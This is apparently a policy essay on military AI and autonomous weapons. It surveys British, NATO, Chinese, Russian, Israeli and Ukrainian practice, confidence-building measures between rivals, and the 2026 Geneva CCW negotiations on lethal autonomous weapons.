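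The British Army's Asgard network uses AI to find targets and suggest weapons for attacking them. A human currently remains in the loop, but the network could technically run without human oversight, according to a press report cited in *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* by Drone Wars, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. If that is correct, a minister could remove the human from the loop by changing an order, without buying a new system.

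War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) warns that faster decisions risk inadvertent escalation, and recommends mandatory testing and more transparency about how Britain uses AI. In August, Burnham secured access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training British military AI. JSP 936 requires officials to satisfy themselves that foreign data meets British policy. They should also consider how much models can learn about a tense peace from data collected during a war.

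### NATO's principles and the pressure to relax limits

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability matters most for accidental escalation because it means people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system.

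The principles do not define how much control is enough, and each member decides for itself when to use force. One ally might require approval of every attack while another lets drones search for targets. If they fought side by side and a drone attacked by mistake, the enemy might not know or care which ally's rules it had followed. A NATO review board has been developing a certification standard, which could have more effect than the principles if members refused to buy systems that failed it.

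Some members are considering looser limits instead. The Financial Times reported a growing debate over whether Western militaries must relax their constraints to compete with adversaries. Semafor reported that a US special operations officer urged caution, saying AI should deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that jamming confused the drones and they locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, an autonomous attack struck NATO territory without provoking retaliation, partly because the drones belonged to a friendly country.

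### China: the Party and its army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party. In 1938, Mao Zedong set the rule that the Party must command the army, never the reverse. Xi Jinping leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces. At lower levels, political officers share authority with military commanders, and Party committees make the major decisions.

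The Party built this system to keep generals loyal, but it also gives Chinese leaders a strong reason to reject a weapon that might start a fight they had not approved. If a weapon attacked an American ship on its own, the Party's leaders would lose control of one of the most important decisions in Chinese politics.

The same leaders want AI-enabled forces quickly. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi called for faster development of uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities. PLA theorists expect AI to speed up the whole process from finding a target to choosing a response. Some have predicted a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for people to follow.

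Purchasing records show how widely the PLA is applying this idea. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed thousands of PLA procurement requests since 2022 and found that it was prototyping AI to pilot uncrewed combat vehicles, track ships, and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants to build, but they are weak evidence of what works and don't reveal how much freedom a commander would give a finished weapon. State television has also shown armed robot dogs in combat drills, but that footage is even weaker evidence.

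The Party's wish for control could encourage some kinds of automation. The CSET researchers suggest that China's leaders want AI partly because they distrust their officers. Hiebert writes that more than half of the PLA's top officers have been purged since Xi began a corruption crackdown in 2022. Automating some decisions would leave fewer of them to officers who might be corrupt or disloyal, and a decision-support system might let Beijing supervise distant operations more closely.

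This could make China more cautious about drones it cannot recall and less cautious about AI in headquarters. RAND judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. A PLA that trusted software more than its own staff could move towards that arrangement. The purges may also make faults harder to find, since an officer worried about his career has little reason to report that a favoured system doesn't work.

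Central control also depends on communication links between Beijing and its forces, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. The PLA has not published rules for what its weapons should do if those links are cut.

### What Beijing says and what Chinese scholars write

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts, and called for weapons to remain under human control. The paper is more explicit about escalation than the American directive or the British list of harms. But China wrote it for other governments, and there is no public evidence that a PLA officer could delay a weapon by citing it.

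In 2018, China defined lethal autonomous weapons narrowly, as ones that, among other things, work without human involvement throughout a task, cannot be stopped, and can learn to exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so China can oppose it while building drones that choose their own targets but have an abort command. Hiebert calls China's position strategically ambiguous.

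Individual scholars have been more open about the technical problems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by CSET's Sam Bresnick, examines Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. Many of these experts doubted that the PLA had enough good military data, or adequate sensors, networks and testing. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. Some experts also feared that untrustworthy AI could cause unintended escalation, friendly fire and harm to civilians.

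These articles are useful evidence because experts writing mainly for Chinese readers have less reason to reassure foreigners. But they reflect the views of individuals who work under censorship, and an expert who identifies a weakness may be asking for money to fix it. The military's own newspaper has published arguments that AI should assist commanders and not replace them, which is closer to an official view but still not a rule. These writings show that there is concern about escalation within China's defence establishment, but not whether that concern prevails when it conflicts with speed.

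### Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022. Russia has told other governments that people remain responsible for its weapons and can control them by limiting their targets and their area and time of operation. Yet Hiebert reports that a Russian diplomat said at the United Nations in 2023 that many delegations prioritised human control, but Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

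The V2U drones that Russia cannot recall suggest that it gives up control when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. Russia is also thought to use Lancet drones that strike autonomously, but outsiders do not know how much people are involved. According to the Russian magazine Expert, the state company Rostec announced serial production of a strike-drone sight with neural-network targeting in November 2025, but this does not show when an operator must approve an attack.

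Israel's best-known practice is its use of decision-support systems. According to Tollast and colleagues, its forces build "banks" of targets before a war and use AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of them. In Gaza, officers reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing an AI-identified target. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, with little chance of noticing an error. Human rights organisations have linked a system called Lavender to large numbers of civilian deaths. Israel denies the allegations, and its military has said that analysts examine targets independently.

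Israel has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewing a target for 20 seconds would break its rules. The reports from Gaza are better evidence about danger to civilians than about escalation between states. Escalation would be a greater concern with a target bank for Iran, because a strike on one mislabelled military site could provoke a government that has long-range missiles.

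Ukraine's public rules are also limited, but its government says a lot about what it does. Its DELTA network, which helps units plan and direct attacks, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to figures cited by POST, the British Parliament's science office. The Saker Scout drone can find and strike infantry and 47 categories of military equipment. Chalk's *Robotics Age Arrives* recounts the argument by Fedorov, the former defence minister, that drones with AI can be more accurate and avoid civilian deaths. That may be true of a drone that recognises its target well, but it leaves open who should choose the target.

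Ukraine's allies have sometimes restrained it for fear of escalation. Until November 2024, for example, the United States did not let it fire long-range American missiles deep into Russia. Such conditions work because the supplier can withhold the weapons, so they are much less effective for drones that Ukraine designs and builds itself.

### Will adversaries ignore human control?

The British government had already made Carns's argument in its response to the Lords inquiry, saying that potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI*. The V2U is evidence for this view.

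The Chinese evidence suggests the opposite, at least for weapons that could start a war with the United States. The Communist Party has spent almost a century making sure its army obeys, and Chinese experts worry about unreliable AI for much the same reasons as Western experts do. Russia also has practical reasons to want predictable weapons, since a drone that goes off course may hit Russian troops.

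Much of the disagreement comes from using "human control" to mean both that a person approves each attack and that weapons stay within set limits. A government may stop requiring approval for each attack and still insist on those limits. Russia has clearly dropped the approval requirement for some drones, but this does not mean that Russia, let alone China, is indifferent to whether its weapons stay within their limits.

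Self-interest does not fully prevent escalation, because a weapon that works as intended can still carry out an order that the other side sees as a major escalation. Militaries also accept less control when the alternative is losing. A government is therefore most likely to keep control when doing so has few drawbacks, or when a mistake could be disastrous.

Britain and its allies should relax a rule in response to an enemy's recklessness only if keeping it would lose them the fight. A ship under missile attack may lose if someone has to approve every shot. Testing weapons, naming who is responsible and making permission expire are much less of a handicap, and they help whether or not the enemy does the same. A Chinese officer who reads that Britain wants to be able to take people out of the loop can also use Carns's argument in Beijing to seek the same ability for China.

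## Can rival states limit the risk together?

A military that strictly controls its own weapons can still end up in a war if a rival misreads them. Rivals could reduce this danger by telling each other how their weapons behave, but they have good reasons not to.

### What a state can safely disclose

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat's gun automatically fires at any craft that comes within 300 metres at more than 40 knots. A foreign captain who doesn't know this might trigger the gun by accident, but an enemy who knows the exact figures can send its attack boats in at 39 knots.

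The owner can avoid this problem by publishing a wider limit, such as a warning to stay 500 metres away. The captain is then safe and the enemy learns little. This works only for behaviour that both sides want to avoid triggering. If the owner discovers that the gun mistakes a common type of fishing boat for an attack craft, a warning might save some fishermen, but it would also show a third party how to start a fight. Most militaries would keep quiet and try to fix the fault.

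A state also has to believe what its rival tells it. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors verified a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No instrument can check a drone's software in this way. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks compute, but their methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect inspection would be out of date as soon as the owner updated the software.

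Visible conduct is much easier to check. A radar operator can see whether an armed drone has crossed a line, though not why it did so. This favours confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps to reduce the risk that states misread each other. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it, but that states could start these measures now.

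### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships followed each other so closely that some collided. The American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet ships on consecutive days in May 1967. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships shadowing each other to keep a safe distance and signal their manoeuvres. It banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. The two navies also agreed to exchange information about incidents and meet every year.

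The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail, which is partly why both navies could accept it. Serious incidents became less common, but relations were improving anyway, so it is hard to say how many the agreement prevented. It also could not settle disputes over navigation rights. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected the American claim to a right of passage.

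Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. They also suggested marking these systems, keeping them out of certain areas and developing international standards for testing.

Some of the 1972 rules would need rewriting for machines. A gun that automatically tracks everything nearby would repeatedly break the ban on aiming at passing ships, so engineers would have to design it to point away from them until it detected a threat. Software would follow a rule about safe distances more consistently than an angry captain, but a rival could exploit that. If an uncrewed boat always gives way, the rival could use a few fishing vessels to push it off its patrol route.

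### Measures that rivals could adopt

Advance notice of tests is probably the easiest measure for rival states to accept. Before flying a swarm near a border for the first time, a state could tell its neighbour when and where the test will happen and how many drones will take part. This would reveal nothing about the drones' software. But the notice has to reach the people watching the radar. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket launch in January 1995, but the Russian radar crews did not get the message, and their alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

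States could mark uncrewed craft, for example with a special light or radio signal. This could prevent some misunderstandings, since people might otherwise take a drone's odd movements for a deliberate threat. It could also make the drone a more tempting target, as Iran's choice to target a drone rather than a crewed aircraft in 2019 suggests. A light that showed whether a weapon was in autonomous mode would be more informative, but rivals could not check that it was accurate. Both sides would switch the markings off in a war.

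Rival navies could agree on how to behave at close quarters by building on rules they already have. The Chinese and American navies both accept a voluntary code from 2014 for unplanned encounters at sea, written with crewed ships in mind. They could add a minimum distance for uncrewed craft and a signal for those craft to stop approaching. Each side would then have to make sure its software recognised the signal.

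A hotline lets governments ask about an incident before they respond to it, but only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officers who talk every month about routine matters are more likely to answer in a crisis than ministers who have never spoken.

A state's explanation of an incident would be more convincing if the state could show that it had not altered its drone's log. Within minutes of an attack, it could give a neutral country the log's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Editing the file would change the code, so if the fingerprint still matched when experts examined the log later, they would know that nobody had altered it since the handover. The state could still have forged the log before then, but a convincing forgery is much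 harder to make in ten minutes than in a month.

Shared testing standards would let states compare how they test without revealing the results. Two rivals might agree that nobody should deploy a weapon that hunts warships until it has passed trials among merchant ships and under jamming. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the United States described voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law of war to autonomous weapons as a confidence-building measure, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. India also wanted to exchange best practice. Such exchanges are useful, but each state would still have to trust that its rival had carried out the tests.

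No-go areas could keep autonomous weapons away from places where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as a disputed strait or the bases of nuclear submarines. A ban on only autonomous weapons there would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the same drone may be autonomous one day and not the next. A ban on all armed uncrewed craft would be far easier to check, but it would also take away drones that states may want.

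### An agreement after a mistaken attack

In the earlier example, a drone in the desert mistakes a water lorry for a missile launcher and destroys it at 3:10 a.m., killing two soldiers. In this version, the two states have agreed to report any unintended attack within ten minutes and to ground all weapons of the same type until they know the cause.

The supervising soldier reports that something has gone wrong. The duty officer of the state that owns the drones calls the other side and says that one drone has attacked without orders and the rest are landing. The officer does not guess at the reason, because an early explanation may turn out to be wrong or incomplete, as India's did after its accidental missile launch in 2022.

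On the other side of the border, the general who takes the call thinks the attack was as likely to be deliberate as accidental. An apology alone should not change that estimate much. If all innocent governments and 80% of guilty ones would apologise, an apology raises the chance of an accident from 50% to only 56% (1 ÷ 1.8). But the general's radar also shows the other drones landing. Suppose 90% of innocent governments would ground their drones and only 10% of guilty ones would, since an attacker needs its drones in the air. That evidence alone would raise the chance of an accident to 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why it helps to agree on actions that a guilty government would not want to take.

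Over the next day, the owner hands over the drone's images, pays compensation and agrees not to fly that type of drone near the border until it passes new tests. The general's government can tell its public that it won these concessions without using force.

Any of these steps could fail. Jamming might block the order to land, and the drones would then appear to be continuing the attack. A drone with no radio, like some V2Us, would never get the order. If the other side's weapons return fire automatically, ten minutes is far too long. The procedure also works only once or twice, because after repeated incidents nobody will believe the apology.

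### Voluntary declarations

The widest set of promises on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, for rigorous testing, for training that reduces automation bias, and for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's directive.

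The declaration also asks states to publish details of how they carry it out, which would give rivals some limited information. But the countries most likely to misread American weapons have made no matching promise.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support from the main military powers. Hiebert reports that China endorsed the joint statement at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the one in Seoul in 2024, which more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the document, Pathways to Action, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined.

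Pathways to Action was meant to put the general ideas of the earlier summits into practice, which may be one reason fewer countries signed. Hiebert thinks middle powers should keep working on a code of conduct so that it is ready when the military powers see its value. A code could well spread that way, as safety standards often do. Until then, it will mostly bind countries that have few autonomous weapons and little reason to fight each other.

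### What the Geneva experts agreed in September

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

A group of government experts worked for three years on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the words of their mandate (United Nations, 2025). They adopted a non-binding text by consensus in early September 2026, after negotiating through the last night.

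The Geneva text's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is close to the American one and makes the same exception for a specific group of targets that people have picked. But the Geneva group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do, according to a United Nations transcript. Anduril's Altius drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition only because of how its operators use it, so it would probably count as autonomous under the Geneva text. An inspector would find capability easier to judge than operators' habits, so the Geneva definition may be more useful for an agreement between rivals.

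The text also requires "control and human judgment", which people can exercise directly or indirectly. Before the last round of changes, the draft explained this in some detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) praised a paragraph that called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", limits on targets, time and area, a way to deactivate the weapon, and a rule that only a human could change its mission.

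Some of that detail was dropped. France later said the missing points included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, the legal review of modified weapons, and the technical details of testing. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment.

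The text's transparency requirement concerns explanation to a weapon's own users and does not oblige anyone to tell a rival anything. In den Bosch told delegates that he had changed one paragraph because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a weapon, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The paragraph now requires that the weapon's use and effects *can* be understood. A good manual might meet this requirement even if the operator never read it. Turkey said that it did not read the text as requiring states to share source code or training data.

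### The October vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The Red Cross said 163 states backed the call, Anews reported. This figure overstates support for binding rules, because the Assembly cannot oblige anyone to negotiate and "an instrument" need not be a treaty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a legally binding ban at the CCW's Review Conference in November.

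At the conference, which ended on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. They did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. The expert group will report in 2028 and is also to make recommendations on that question.

The word "elaborate" in the new mandate was a compromise, because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The new mandate still goes further than the old one, which allowed the experts to write only elements of an instrument. But a state that wants no treaty has given up very little, since it can block one in 2028.

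WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations. They argue partly that the law needs to be clearer, and Austria fears it will lose its force if every country interprets it for itself. The seven countries also point out that more than ten years of discussion have not kept up with the weapons. Several softened their demands in the final hours of the talks because they feared leaving with nothing.

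The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, and restricts all others. It argues that a commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot make sure an attack spares civilians. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law already applies, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week in November, so the other delegations had to continue informally.

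The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It argues that the technology is changing quickly and that experts have not yet worked out how the law applies to these weapons or when a modified weapon needs a new review. These gaps are real, and France named some of them too. But five more years would also give the Pentagon time to field the weapons before states agree on rules for them. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, according to EU diplomats whom Stanciuc cites.

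Other countries fall in between. France wanted a document with both binding and voluntary parts. India worries that new rules could stigmatise a useful technology and wants time for deliberation. China committed itself to almost nothing when it said in September that it supported developing rules within the convention and would accept a mandate that everyone could agree on.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stronger rules, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both those treaties and would very likely stay out of this one.

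### Which proposals would limit escalation?

Most of the debate in Geneva is about protecting people caught up in war, not about preventing one. Some proposals would do both:

| Proposal | Civilian protection | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Large benefit | Small benefit, since ships and radars remain targets |
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Large benefit | Fewer accidents |
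| Limits on targets, time and area | Large benefit | Large benefit if they exclude sensitive targets |
| Marking and agreed distances | Small benefit | Fewer misreadings, mainly in peacetime |
| Hotlines and incident explanations | Small benefit | Large benefit after a mistake |
| No-go areas | Depends on who lives there | Fewer dangerous encounters |

Upholding the law of war and preventing escalation are different aims, because a lawful attack can still be disastrous. Suppose two states have exchanged a few shots over an island, and an autonomous boat then sinks an enemy frigate with 150 sailors aboard. A warship is a lawful target in an armed conflict and no civilian has died, but the other government will probably respond with far more force. By contrast, the deaths in Zaporizhzhia were the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent, but they did not visibly escalate the war.

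Governments know about the danger of escalation. A 2023 First Committee resolution expressed concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and lower the threshold for conflict. It passed by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. But the CCW exists to limit weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, so its experts mostly discuss the law of war. In den Bosch's summary of the September text covers human control, risk reduction and accountability, but mentions no channel for rivals to explain an accident to each other.

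Preventing escalation also requires different participants. A treaty to protect civilians can do some good without the largest military powers, because it discourages other countries from buying the weapons and stigmatizes their use. But a treaty that neither the United States nor China joined would do nothing to prevent a clash between their drones. The two countries could agree on how far apart their uncrewed boats should stay without needing the consent of 126 others. Such an agreement wouldn't ban any weapon, so it would avoid the main American and Russian objection to a treaty.

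The United States has resisted even some voluntary discussions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, it voted with Russia in December 2025 against a resolution to hold informal exchanges on military AI, but the resolution passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States may have objected to the forum more than the subject, since it speaks warmly of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where it has a veto.

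China is reluctant for a different reason. Its officials have long suspected that rules for safe encounters would make American patrols near the Chinese coast less risky and therefore more frequent. If Beijing wants American captains to be nervous, it benefits from not explaining how its drones behave. The Soviet Union could have reasoned the same way in 1972, but by then its ships were spending more time far from home and had as much to lose from a collision. China's navy is now also sailing further from its coast, which may gradually change Beijing's view.
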